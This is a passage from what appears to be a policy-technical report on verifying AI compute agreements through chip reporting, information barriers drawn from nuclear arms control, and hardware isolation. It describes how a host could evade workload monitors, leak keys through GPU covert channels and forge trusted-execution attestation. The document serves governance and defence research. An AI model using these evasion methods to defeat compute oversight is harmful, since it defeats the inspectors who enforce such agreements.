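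If the host commits separately to each chip's record for each hour, the inspector can check a random sample instead of every record. If 1% of the records are false, a sample of 300 would miss all of them only about 5% of the time, since 0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.05. This assumes the inspector can recognise a false record on seeing it, because the fingerprint proves only that the record has not changed since the host committed to it.

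The inspector still learns the contents of any records they open. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that such audits would not necessarily protect privacy. They suggest that when data cannot be checked automatically, the inspector's representative could read it in a controlled room and take away only what they can remember. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes another option, in which the inspector re-runs part of a declared workload in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, but calls building one "a tall order".

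### Proofs that reveal only the answer

A zero-knowledge proof could, in principle, remove the need to open any records. It is a string of data that convinces anyone who checks it that a statement is true, without revealing why. Here the statement might be that the prover knows records and salts that match the fingerprints, and that the operations in those records add up to less than 10^25. The inspector would learn that the sum is below the limit and nothing else about the records.

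This arrangement appeals to the host because the host can produce the proof itself. A false statement will fail the check no matter who wrote it. The governance units still have to sign the meter readings, but the signed readings stay on the host's premises, and the host writes the message that leaves. This is close to Lampson's 1973 remedy, in which the customer determines everything in the outgoing message.

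The method is limited by the computation needed to produce proofs, which for neural networks is typically many thousands of times the computation being proved. In 2024, Kaizen, a system for proving that a developer trained a network correctly, took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image classifier with ten million parameters. A GPU does such a step in a fraction of a second. Frontier models have many thousands of times more parameters and take huge numbers of steps, so proving a whole frontier training run is out of reach and will be for some time, even if proof systems have become much faster since 2024.

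Adding up 4,000 signed meter readings takes very little computation, and proving that the total falls below a threshold would probably take one server minutes at most. Zero-knowledge proofs could therefore plausibly replace the fleet total soon, but they cannot yet replace the meters or the re-running of workloads. Such a proof would not detect false readings, such as those from a meter the host has tampered with, because it shows only that the signed readings add up to less than the limit.

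### Coarse reports are easier to cheat

Limiting what the report contains makes the inspector's job harder. In 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* called it "likely difficult" to classify a chip's work from measures such as power draw against a well-resourced state. The 2026 experiments are more encouraging, but their hardest cases show why inspectors want detail.

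In Rahman and Tajdari's hardest case, the evader knew how the classifier worked and hid small weight updates among long stretches of ordinary inference. The classifier caught only 43% of the training. Gargiulo and Kulp tested a similar disguise and caught 48% to 88%. When they added a rule that looks for the brief dip in power as the weights change, detection rose to at least 98%. Averaging the power readings over even a few minutes would hide that dip.

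The obvious compromise is to analyse the detailed measurements on site and send out only the result. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a method that could work this way. He recorded the supply current of one H200 while it did permitted work, fitted a model to those recordings, and raised an alarm whenever the current later looked different, so an inspector would need to see only the alarms. The method detected all 188 complete episodes of training hidden between periods of inference, some only five seconds long, with a median delay of three seconds.

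Alarms are also reports, however. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate 4,000 chips would produce about 450 an hour, and each would tempt the inspector to ask for more data. (A rate estimated from one alarm is very uncertain, and inspectors could demand stronger evidence before acting.)

The method can also fail in a way that an inspector who sees only "no alarm" could not detect. Kimpson set the threshold using 340 five-second windows of permitted work. When he added 18 windows of training to them, as a cheating host might, the monitor missed a run in which training and inference shared the GPU, and it raised no alarms on permitted work. Testing the monitor on openly declared training would not have exposed the problem, because it still flagged more than 99% of that training.

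Local analysis also depends on measurements that the host cannot forge. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out that someone who controls the server can reset, forge or suppress the counters on current GPUs. They propose sending the chip timed puzzles instead, which it takes longer to answer when it is busy with other work. This is harder to fake, but it lets the inspector learn how busy the chip is.

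Coarse reports are the better choice for location. The rule usually concerns a country, so a more precise location adds little, and a smuggled chip that stops responding is suspicious in itself. Weekly checks at unpredictable times would probably work almost as well as hourly ones, because moving a cluster abroad and restarting it is unlikely to take less than a week. Weekly checks would also reveal much less about the host's outages and new sites. However, a chip switched off for repairs looks the same as one being shipped, so some missed checks will need an explanation or a visit.

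How coarsely a host can round its reported computing total depends on the size of its fleet. If each chip can do 10^15 operations a second, 4,000 chips can do about 1.3 × 10^26 in a year. Rounding that total to within 5% could hide about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is less than a run at the EU threshold. The same rounding on 100,000 chips could hide 1.6 × 10^26, or about sixteen such runs. A large host therefore has to report a more precise figure than a small one, or a yes-or-no answer that the governance units compute from precise figures.

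The records behind that answer must also cover every chip, because one missing cluster would make the answer worthless. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls this compute accounting. A host shows that it has not trained a forbidden model by showing that its declared work adds up to everything its chips could have done. The most promising arrangement for computing is thus for the host to keep complete, detailed records and send the inspector fingerprints of them, along with one answer for the whole fleet. Under this arrangement, the governance units must read a great deal of information that they must not pass on.

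## How nuclear inspectors built information barriers

Arms-control scientists have spent more than thirty years trying to build equipment that examines the secret interior of a nuclear warhead and reports only an agreed answer. US-Russian treaties have limited missiles and bombers, which satellites and visiting inspectors can count. A treaty that limited the warheads themselves would need a way to confirm that an object awaiting dismantlement is a real warhead. Otherwise, the host country could dismantle dummies and keep the real ones.

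A warhead gives off neutrons and gamma rays, which a detector can pick up through a closed container. The spectrum of gamma-ray energies identifies the material, but it also gives clues to the amount and arrangement of plutonium or uranium in the warhead, details that all nuclear states guard closely. Macdonald and Kemp (2018), in *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols*, write that fear of leaks has kept warhead checks out of practical use for more than fifty years.

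### From detector to light

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began the Trilateral Initiative to let the agency check plutonium that the two states had removed from their weapons programmes. Shea (2001), who headed the agency's office for the project, writes in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* that the three parties considered every measurement method they could find and concluded that each could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. They therefore turned to an information barrier, equipment that measures something secret and shows only a simple, agreed result.

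Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, describe the design. It works in four steps:

1. One detector counts neutrons and another records the gamma-ray spectrum.
2. Small computers in a shielded cabinet work out from these how much plutonium is present and of what kind.
3. A comparator checks three properties, called attributes, against agreed thresholds. Is there any plutonium? Is the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1, as in weapons-grade material? Is the mass above an agreed minimum?
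4. A one-way link passes a yes or no for each question to a display outside the cabinet, which could be as simple as a green or red light.

Three two-colour lights can show eight combinations, so by the earlier counting rule they can leak at most three bits per object.

Most of the design is meant to prevent secret information from getting out. The computers have no hard drives. Their programs are stored in read-only memory, and the measurements are stored in memory that loses its contents without power. Operators can only press a few switches. If anyone opens the cabinet during a secret measurement, a separate circuit called the security watchdog cuts the power and erases the data.

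The system also has an open mode, in which inspectors can watch the raw data while the system measures unclassified samples. The watchdog has no data link to the measuring equipment, so the equipment receives no signal about whether a sample is classified. This gives inspectors some reason to expect the equipment to behave the same way in both modes.

The thresholds need as much care as the electronics. In the summer of 2000, US laboratories demonstrated a barrier on a real weapon component to a Russian delegation. They set the mass threshold at 500 grams because the United States had already made public that every plutonium core in its weapons contains at least that much, so the Russians learned nothing new from a "yes". But the 2017 MIT paper *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique* points out that attributes have to describe real warheads and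 so may be secret themselves.

Macdonald and Kemp give a formula for how much an inspector should expect to learn from a result:

learning = *I*(Θ; *X*) + *D*(*p*(*X*) ‖ *p*₀(*X*))

Θ is the secret property and *X* is the result. The term *I* is the mutual information between them, which depends only on the warheads and the equipment. *D* measures how far the inspector's expectations of the result, *p*₀, were from the truth, *p*. The owner can calculate *I* but can only guess *D*.

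Suppose all warheads of some type pass a test, and the inspector had given that a one in 1,000 chance. Then *I* is zero, because the result never varies, but *D* is log₂ 1,000, or about ten bits. A badly mistaken inspector can therefore learn much more than one bit from a single yes. The one-bit limit from counting outputs applies only to the average over possible answers, weighted by how likely the inspector thought each one. Choosing a threshold that is already public avoids this problem, because the inspector then expects a yes.

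But broad thresholds make cheating easier, which is Hecla and Danagoulian's main criticism of attributes in *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017). If inspectors checked only mass, a host could pass the 500-gram test with a fraction of a warhead's plutonium and keep the rest. The alternative is to compare each object with a template, a warhead that both sides already accept as real, perhaps because inspectors picked it at random from a deployed missile. Inspectors can catch more hoaxes this way, but somebody has to store the template's spectrum, which is secret.

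### Certification and authentication

The host must be sure that the equipment reveals no secrets, which is called certification, and the inspector must be sure that the same equipment gives true results, which is called authentication.

If the host builds the box, the inspector has to worry about a hidden switch that turns the light green for a dummy. If the inspector builds it, the host has to worry about a hidden memory or transmitter. Each side would like to take the box apart, but this worries the other side further. A host that examines the equipment alone before the measurement could alter it, and an inspector who examines it afterwards could find traces of the secret.

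The New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, had rules for checking equipment that the inspectors supplied. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes them. The inspectors sent the equipment 30 days ahead, the host could spend eight hours partly dismantling it while the inspectors watched, and it stayed in a building the host controlled between uses. Both sides could accept these rules because the equipment only counted neutrons, mostly to confirm that an object was *not* nuclear.

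The Trilateral parties needed a far more capable instrument. They decided that the host country would have to manufacture it and certify it against espionage, which ruled out the IAEA's normal ways of checking its own equipment. Shea called authentication "the most challenging IAEA task".

Arms-control scientists can design the equipment jointly and publish its plans and source code, so that neither side has to accept a part it cannot explain. They can also keep the equipment simple, which makes it harder to hide a function in it. If the equipment stores no data, the host can more easily release it after the inspection.

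Random selection lets an inspector look inside the equipment without opening the unit that measured the warhead. Suppose the host supplies two supposedly identical units. The inspector randomly picks one for the measurement and takes the other home to dismantle. The unit used for the measurement never leaves the host's site. If the host altered one unit, the inspector has a 50% chance of taking it home, and if the host altered both, the inspector is certain to take home an altered one. When the inspector supplies the equipment, the host picks which unit to use and which to dismantle.

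More copies improve the odds. In a scheme described by Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, the inspector supplies *n* copies, the host tests all but two to destruction, and the two sides use the remaining pair interchangeably. They put the chance that a malicious substitution goes unnoticed at

*p* = 2 / [*n*(*n* − 1)],

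which is 1 in 45 for ten copies. This is the chance that the host happens to spare one particular pair, so it fits a trick that needs both survivors to be altered. If the inspector altered only one unit in ten, that unit survives one time in five. One may be enough for a leak, since a unit that leaks silently would give the same results as its honest twin. In either case the calculation assumes that the host would recognise an altered unit on taking it apart.

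### What the trials found

The Trilateral Initiative ran from 1996 to 2002 and involved 98 joint events, according to *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014). US experts showed a first prototype at Los Alamos in June 1999 and gave a fuller demonstration in 2000. In the second demonstration, they measured two unclassified plutonium samples in open mode, then the weapon component in secure mode. They then remeasured one of the samples, chosen by the Russians, in secure mode to show that the answers stayed the same. Finally, they showed that the watchdog shut the system down when someone tried to breach the barrier.

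Langner and colleagues reported that both prototypes had intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when nobody could see any diagnostic information. The team spent a long time hunting for the causes and suggested a display of error codes that only the host could read. Engineers who maintain governance units without seeing what they process will probably have the same problem.

The Initiative ended before anyone used such a system on declared stocks, but work on the instrument continued. Smith and MacArthur (2019), in *AVNG*, record that the United States paid for a version that the Russian weapons laboratory VNIIEF built and demonstrated in 2009. No treaty has adopted this version, which was roughly the size of a room and relied more on software to control access to the secret data than American designs had.

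**The UK-Norway Initiative** began in 2007. Hoibraten (2011) describes it as the first collaboration on warhead dismantlement between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help Norway develop a weapon, so a leak would have been illegal. In a 2009 role-play exercise, British inspectors from the fictional country of Luvania monitored the dismantling of a mock weapon, with Norway playing the host country, Torland. The two countries swapped roles in 2010. They also built two information barriers together. The first recognised cobalt-60, a stand-in for weapon material, and the second was designed to measure the ratio of two plutonium isotopes. The partners published the software and circuit diagrams.

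Britain and Norway later joined the United States and Sweden in the Quadrilateral Nuclear Verification Partnership. In 2020 the partnership published a report on an exercise called LETTERPRESS. In 2022 it held a Data Authentication Demonstration to explore how far host and inspector could trust the same hardware, software and data. Vavrek and colleagues say LETTERPRESS dealt more with verification in general than with authentication, which they still consider an open problem after both projects.

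In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) attribute the slow progress on information barriers to complicated electronics. One earlier American system ran on Windows XP. They built their barrier from an Apple IIe, a computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor, designed in the 1970s, has 4,237 transistors, and hobbyists have photographed and redrawn the whole chip. Kütt and Glaser also argue that nobody could plausibly have hidden a back door in it forty years earlier to defeat an inspection system that did not yet exist.

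The device compares an object with a template. It records 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes, sorts them into 12 energy bands and computes

χ² = Σ (*Mᵢ* − *Tᵢ*)² / *Tᵢ*,

where *Mᵢ* is the object's count in band *i* and *Tᵢ* is the template's. A large χ² means the object is different. Kütt and Glaser used a cobalt-60 source as the genuine item and added a weak caesium-137 source to make the fake. They measured each 150 times, and the two sets of scores did not overlap.

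Tests of the prototype are good evidence that a very simple computer can do the job, though they used laboratory sources, not warheads. They don't show how an inspector would confirm that the chip in the box really is an old 6502. Kütt and Glaser suggest X-ray microscopy or proof of the chip's age. The prototype could also save spectra to a floppy disk for testing, which a real barrier must not be able to do.

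Vavrek and colleagues adapted fuzz testing, a software technique that feeds a system random inputs. Before handing the equipment to the host, the inspector measures a radioactive source many times with randomly chosen settings and keeps the list of settings secret. After getting the equipment back, the inspector repeats the measurements with the same settings and compares the results, allowing for the randomness of radioactive decay. A difference suggests that the host has altered the program, a software library or the hardware.

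The team tested this on a sodium iodide detector with two kinds of sabotage. In the first, altered software added 10% to the counts between 2 and 3 pm, when the inspection was due, so that a warhead missing a tenth of its material would look complete. The random settings included the time on the system's clock, so 38 of 100 repeat measurements set off the alarm, compared with none on the untouched system. In the second, the software corrected the total whenever it looked wrong, and 70 of 100 measurements set off the alarm. The team had to double the alarm threshold for that test, probably because the detector's response had drifted, and the untouched system still gave one false alarm.

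Because the tests used caesium, software that reacts only to weapons-grade material would pass. The method also suits information barriers poorly, as Vavrek and colleagues acknowledge, because a barrier takes few inputs and outputs only one to six bits. And because the method checks for changed results, it would miss an alteration that leaks data without changing the results.

### Measurements that never record the secret

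All the barriers described so far record the secret and are designed to keep it from leaking. In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a warhead check that never records the secret. It is a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof that uses neutrons instead of mathematics.

The inspector shines a beam of neutrons through the object onto a grid of detectors. Normally the counts would form an image of the interior. But the host has secretly loaded every detector in advance with the complement of the count it expects from a genuine warhead. If the template produces *Tᵢ* counts at position *i*, the host loads *N* − *Tᵢ*, where *N* is an agreed number. An object that produces *Cᵢ* counts leaves a total of

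*N* − *Tᵢ* + *Cᵢ*.

For a genuine warhead, *Cᵢ* equals *Tᵢ* on average, so every detector ends near *N* and the image is blank. A fake leaves a pattern where it differs from the template.

Neutron counts fluctuate at random, and the fluctuations could reveal the secret if the loaded part did not fluctuate too. The host therefore loads random counts from the same kind of distribution, with an average of *N* − *Tᵢ*. The total then varies exactly as a count with average *N* would, whatever *Tᵢ* is, so the method satisfies noninterference as long as the host is honest.

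A dishonest host might load the complement of a fake. To prevent this, the host prepares two grids that should be identical, and the inspector randomly assigns one to the template and the other to the candidate. If the host loaded one grid for the template and the other for the fake, the inspector has a 50% chance of exposing the mismatch. Over ten rounds, the host would escape detection about once in a thousand attempts.

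A team that included Glaser and Goldston tested key parts of the method in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). The detectors contain droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons strike them, so they have no electronics that anyone would need to trust.

Hecla and Danagoulian object that fast neutrons pass through most heavy elements in nearly the same way. A host could replace the plutonium with depleted uranium, which is cheap and useless as a warhead core, and the image might stay blank. Slower neutrons avoid this problem because each isotope strongly absorbs them at its own energies, called resonances. To hide the core's shape, the host puts a mask in the beam that is thick where the core is thin, so that every neutron crosses the same total amount of material. In simulations, the core and its mask looked the same as a flat plate,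 and about 100,000 neutrons were enough to expose a core made of plutonium from a power reactor. The inspector learns an upper limit on the core's mass, but the host can make the mask thick enough for that limit to be useless, such as "less than 10 kg" for a core that everyone assumes weighs about 6 kg.

*A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) showed experimentally that the resonance method is feasible. The experiment still relied on a digital recorder, which somebody would have to certify.

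Kowitt and colleagues removed the recorder in 2026. Slower neutrons take longer to reach the detector, so their arrival time reveals their energy. The circuit counts neutrons only within an agreed window of a few microseconds and short-circuits all pulses outside that window before anything can record them. It consists of about 500 ordinary components, such as resistors and transistors, which an inspector can X-ray or cut open. Raw pulses pass through only 15 of them. The result appears as a binary number on a row of lights.

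The team measured highly enriched uranium as the genuine item and depleted uranium as the fake, behind a foil whose thickness would be secret in a real inspection. They compared counts at a uranium-235 resonance with counts at energies where neither material has one. The ratio was 0.372 for the genuine item and 0.482 for the fake, a gap of six standard deviations. They have not yet tested objects of the wrong shape, and they have no procedure for certifying the neutron source, the detector or the cables. They also excluded results from some days because the neutron source was too unsteady. Still, their barrier is probably the easiest to check of any built so far. No state has yet tried to verify under a treaty that another has dismantled warheads, so neither this barrier nor any earlier one has faced a real adversary.

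### How far the comparison reaches

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) is cautiously optimistic that nuclear experience can guide the checking of AI chips. He finds that the strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failure. He also notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missile bases were, which suggests that states could accept disclosing data centre locations. He argues that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than ones nuclear negotiators have managed.

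The track record Baker cites, however, comes from systems that counted missiles, measured civilian nuclear material in the open, or monitored for test explosions. None of them depended on an information barrier. His optimism also depends on someone first developing private and secure ways to inspect the hardware, which nuclear scientists have not finished doing.

Warhead checks are also a much easier setting. They are rare, people from both sides are in the room, and the equipment is a single-purpose box with no network connection. Chip reports would come from thousands of units over several years, with nobody watching. If the host gave each of the 4,000 chips in the earlier example the eight-hour examination that New START allowed, one examiner would need about 16 working years.

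| Remedy | Warhead check | Chip reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed yes-or-no answer | A few bits per object | Works, but the bits add up over years of reports |
| Joint, published design | Covers the whole device | Realistic for a small separate unit, hardly for the accelerator |
| Random selection | One unit used, one taken apart | Works, until a firmware update changes the units |
| Simple parts | 4,237 transistors, or 500 components | Separate unit only |
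| No stored data | Switching off erases everything | Partly: the unit must keep its key, and a meter its total |
| Joint supervision | Both sides in the room | Does not carry over |
| Never recording the secret | Mask or preloaded detectors | No direct equivalent for a computation |

Updates cause the most trouble. The Trilateral design kept its programs in memory that nobody could rewrite, so an examination stayed valid as long as the seals held. On Petrie and colleagues' guarantee processor, an examination would stay valid only until the next update. Random selection has the same weakness, because inspectors who take chips apart (covered in a later section) cannot check code that is installed afterwards.

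Simple processors can be too slow for chip governance. A location check may allow about ten milliseconds for a reply. A 6502 running at 1 MHz executes only a few thousand instructions in that time, far too few for a digital signature, so the unit would have to send a quick, simple reply and sign it later. Signing also adds a problem that a light bulb does not have, because a valid signature can hide a message.

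Nuclear states build their own instruments, so the inspector is the one who needs assurance, and most of the nuclear work is about authentication. A Malaysian cloud company cannot build its own Nvidia chips, so for exported chips the harder problem is certification. A small separate unit with a public design might restore the nuclear arrangement. The host's own country could manufacture it, as the Trilateral parties intended for their barrier, and the inspector could take random copies apart. That would not help with firmware inside the accelerator.

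The closest nuclear parallel to continuous chip reporting is a proposal for tracking warheads through cryptographic records. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposes a "passport" for each warhead. Whenever the warhead moves or changes status, its owner adds a commitment to the passport, with a zero-knowledge proof that the change obeys the treaty. Each commitment combines an American and a Russian hash function and stays secure as long as one of them does, so neither side has to trust the other's standard. An AI chip host could use the same method, for instance by pairing an American function with the Chinese standard SM3. The scheme assumes that the owner's inventory records are true. Perry and Zhukov argue that they would be, since a state that kept false records could lose track of its own weapons. A data centre has a similar but weaker incentive,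 because it needs accurate job records to run and to bill its customers.

Kowitt and colleagues' circuit uses simple components to discard most of the signal before any digital part can record it. A monitor on a chip's power cable could do the same with a filter of a few resistors and capacitors that passes only slow changes. The host could check the filter with an oscilloscope, and no firmware update could make the monitor record the detail that the filter had removed. But the filter would also remove the brief dips in power that best reveal hidden training, so the inspector might well refuse it.

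## Keeping the reporting circuit away from the workload

A governance unit cannot leak what it never receives. Suppose that over some period the unit can receive any of *N*₁ different inputs from the accelerator and can send any of *N*₂ different reports. By the counting rule given earlier, the reports then leak at most

min(log₂ *N*₁, log₂ *N*₂)

bits about the workload. Coarse reports reduce *N*₂, while limiting the unit's connections to the accelerator reduces *N*₁. The limit on inputs holds even if the host has overlooked a way out. A unit with a hidden radio could send as many bits as it liked, but no more about the workload than it had received.

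How much data the unit needs depends on the inspector's questions. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) lists five possible sources: the accelerator's memory, its instructions, the traffic between chips, performance counters and power draw. The arrangements below differ in which of these the unit receives.

### A counter that receives only totals

The most restrictive arrangement would put the meter on the accelerator and the signing key in a separate unit. At a fixed time each day, the meter would send its total over a one-way connection, such as a small light facing a light sensor, and the unit would sign it. Because the unit could not send signals back to the accelerator, it could not request other data or switch the chip off.

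Suppose the meter counts in steps of 10^18 operations and carries any remainder over to the next day. A chip that does 10^15 operations a second completes at most 87 steps a day, so the daily total can take 88 values, or about 6.5 bits. The meter must send the tally only once a day, because a pulse at each step would let the unit follow the chip's activity through the day.

A hidden function on the accelerator could still pass secrets to the reporting circuit by running dummy operations to change the total. At 6.5 bits a day, a 256-bit key would take 40 days to leak from one chip, but 4,000 chips each sending different bits could leak it in a day. The host therefore still needs a coarse report for the whole fleet.

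Nvidia's existing counters don't work this way because firmware can access them, so the chipmaker would have to build the link. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures power instead, which needs less help from the chipmaker. But its high-resolution readings can show what kind of work a chip is doing.

A daily total supports only claims about how much computing each chip did. Petrie and Aarne point out that a developer could present several training runs as unrelated when they are stages of one large run. To catch this, the unit has to track which data passed from one run to the next.

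### Firmware on the accelerator

Nvidia GPUs reportedly contain between 10 and 40 small processors for internal tasks. Some of them run the GPU System Processor, which communicates with the server's driver software and, in a description that Petrie and Aarne quote, "has full access to everything in the GPU". Reporting code running there could read model weights, training data and keys, and send them out by any route the chip has.

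This access would let the code support almost any claim, and the chipmaker could install it on chips it has already sold. But the host would have to trust the chipmaker that the code reads no more than it needs. The inspector would also be at risk from the host, because on chips without the right protection, a brief, well-timed disturbance of the supply voltage can make the chip accept firmware that the manufacturer never signed.

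Even if a chipmaker confined the reporting code to its own block of memory, the code would still share other parts of the chip with the workload, and researchers have repeatedly sent data through such parts.

### How information crosses shared hardware

Two programs that cannot read each other's data can still communicate if they share a part that handles only a few requests at a time. The sender keeps the part busy to send a 1 and leaves it idle to send a 0. The receiver times its own requests, which take longer when the part is busy. This method, called a covert channel, needs a cooperating sender, such as a hidden function in the accelerator. Without one, the same delays form a side channel, which usually reveals less information, such as which program is running.

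Han and Talbot (2026), in *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks*, built such a covert channel inside Nvidia GPUs. Each GPU core has four units that check whether data is already in the core's cache, and together they handle one load instruction at a time. The sender issued loads that kept these units busy for as long as possible, while the receiver timed its own simple loads. Both programs read the same clock, so they could agree in advance when each bit would start. On an H100, with a sender and a receiver on each of its 132 cores, the channel carried 44 million bits a second with an error rate below 1%. At that rate, sending one terabyte of weights would take about two days. The older V100 and A100 managed 20 million and 27 million bits a second, so the channel has become faster with each generation.

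Other studies have measured channels between separate GPUs and between partitions of one chip:

| Study | Shared part | Hardware | Bits per second | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Spy in the GPU-box* (2022) | Level 2 cache | Several GPUs in one server | 32 million | 1.3% |
| *Beyond the Bridge* (2024) | NVLink, Nvidia's link between GPUs | Two V100s | 45,500 | 3.2% |
| *NVBleed* (2025) | NVLink | Servers with P100s or V100s | 70,600 | 4.8% |
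| *PAGE404* (2026) | Counters that track memory use | Partitions of one GH200 | 8,500 | 1.5% |
| Han and Talbot (2026) | Cache lookup units | H100 | 44 million | Under 1% |

These are the speeds at which data can move between two programs inside a server. To leave the building, the data would still have to go out in a report or over some other link.

The main commercial defence is Multi-Instance GPU, an Nvidia feature that divides a GPU into partitions, each with its own cores and share of memory. It should close Han and Talbot's channel, which needs both programs on the same core, although they did not report testing this. But the partitions still share some hardware. The survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) cites a covert channel through a cache of memory addresses that Nvidia had not properly divided. *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning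 and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (2026) found that partitions do not compete for memory bandwidth but do share the link between the GPU and the server's main processor.

PAGE404 exploited a different shared part on Nvidia's GH200, which combines a GPU with a main processor. The chip counts how often the GPU uses each region of the main processor's memory and moves busy regions closer to the GPU. All partitions share one pool of counters. A sender in one partition can use up the pool and erase the count for a receiver in another, which then notices that its data has not moved when it should have. At 8,500 bits a second, leaking a terabyte of weights would take about 30 years, but leaking a 256-bit key would take 0.03 seconds.

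Nvidia told the PAGE404 researchers that it does not consider the leak a security issue, because it is coarse and customers who distrust each other do not share NVLink. The researchers replied that their attack doesn't need a shared NVLink. They propose giving each partition its own counters and its own driver, but they have not tested this and warn that the leak might move to the software that manages the drivers.

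Defences that depend on software settings are weaker still. NVBleed also used counters that show how much traffic crosses the links. Nvidia has released a driver update that can restrict access to these counters, but cloud customers can install an older driver. On Google's cloud, installing one let a customer's virtual machine observe the traffic of another virtual machine that used different GPUs.

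Parts that share a power supply or a clock can affect each other too. Heavy work makes a chip draw more power and heat up, and the chip may then lower its clock speed, which slows everything that runs on the same clock. In 2022, the Hertzbleed attack used this effect on ordinary processors to turn differences in power into delays that another computer could measure over a network. None of the studies in the table measured a power or clock channel. Putting the reporting code on another GPU in the same server may not isolate it from the workload, since *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes a channel between GPUs through the server's main memory.

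Sharing hardware also puts the inspector at risk, because the host can attack the reporting code from the workload's side. Han and Talbot recovered a complete 128-bit encryption key by timing a program that encrypted data on an H100. They needed one million measurements under ideal conditions, and more when the cipher's tables had a standard layout. They also slowed a matrix multiplication by a factor of 563 by running a tiny program beside it. A host could use the same method to delay reporting code that ran on the GPU's main cores.

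### Trusted execution environments

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that the trusted execution environment on Nvidia's Blackwell chips covers GPU memory and encrypts the links to the main processor and to other GPUs. The GPU releases the keys for these links only after attestation succeeds. The H100, by contrast, leaves its memory and the links between GPUs unencrypted, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025).

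For governance, the host would run a checking program inside the protected area along with the workload. Petrie and Aarne describe two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, working on a similar approach. Keys in the main processor and the GPU sign a record of the software the machine starts with, and another key signs the code and data the developer loads later. An auditor who receives the full logs can then check how the developer trained a model. If the checking program did the audit itself, the auditor would need only the result.

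Running a checking program in a protected environment can support detailed claims about work done there, but it cannot show that the developer did no other work elsewhere. It also does little to stop the program from leaking secrets. The environment keeps outsiders from reading the program's data, but the program can read the workload and write anything in its report. The host's main protection is attestation, which can show that the program is the one both sides have published and examined.

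In 2025, two teams showed that this attestation can fail. Each placed a small device between a server's memory modules and their slots. The environments they attacked encrypt everything in memory, but they always turn the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text. An attacker who sees the scrambled text repeat can work out what some of it stands for. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies this repetition as a major cause of both attacks and says that fixing it requires new hardware. Older versions for personal computers changed the encryption with every write, but *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that manufacturers gave this up to protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

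Chuang and colleagues built the device for their attack, TEE.fail, for under $1,000 using second-hand parts. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. They extracted an attestation key from a server that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date, and could then sign false reports at will. They also passed Nvidia's GPU attestation while running unprotected workloads, by presenting an attestation from a different computer. The other attack, Battering RAM, used a device that cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university where part of the team works.

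With these attacks, a host could forge reports more easily than an outsider could steal the host's secrets, because the host has the servers in its own building. The attacks can expose secrets, as when Chuang and colleagues read a private key out of a protected program, but an outsider would first have to get into the data centre and install a device. A host that guards its own building is fairly safe from this, while one that rents servers in someone else's building has to trust the landlord.

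Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a security notice about the attack, repeats the company's position that its product does not protect against physical attacks of this kind. TEE Anchor notes that tightly guarded data centres are harder to attack. This reassures a cloud customer who trusts the guards, but not an inspector, because the guards work for the host.

Some attacks need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan server processors derive their attestation keys. All these attacks targeted the main processor, not the GPU. But Nvidia's scheme relies on a protected environment on the main processor, so a failure there undermines what the GPU reports.

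### The guarantee processor

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) design moves the checking program onto a separate "guarantee processor", which is sealed in an enclosure with the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne compare several places to put this processor. For robust claims they favour an "interlock", in which the processor sits on the only path by which data and instructions enter the accelerator. It can then check the work without relying on the accelerator's own reports.

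The design's advantage over a total per chip is that it can follow data from one chip to another. For a claim about how much computing went into a model, it would work like this:

1. Each accelerator switches off for long enough to lose any data in its memory, then restarts.
2. Its guarantee processor creates a new session number and sets that session's count of operations to zero.
3. Whenever the accelerator sends data to another one, its guarantee processor attaches a log with the count for every accelerator whose work could have influenced that data.
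4. The receiving guarantee processor adds any new entries to its own log, and where both logs cover the same accelerator, it keeps the higher count.

The log has to list accelerators separately to avoid counting work twice. Suppose one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. A single running total would add the returned 3,000 to the original 2,000 and give 5,000. With separate entries, the first chip's log would show 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for its partner. A log for a million accelerators would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small next to the gigabytes that training chips exchange.

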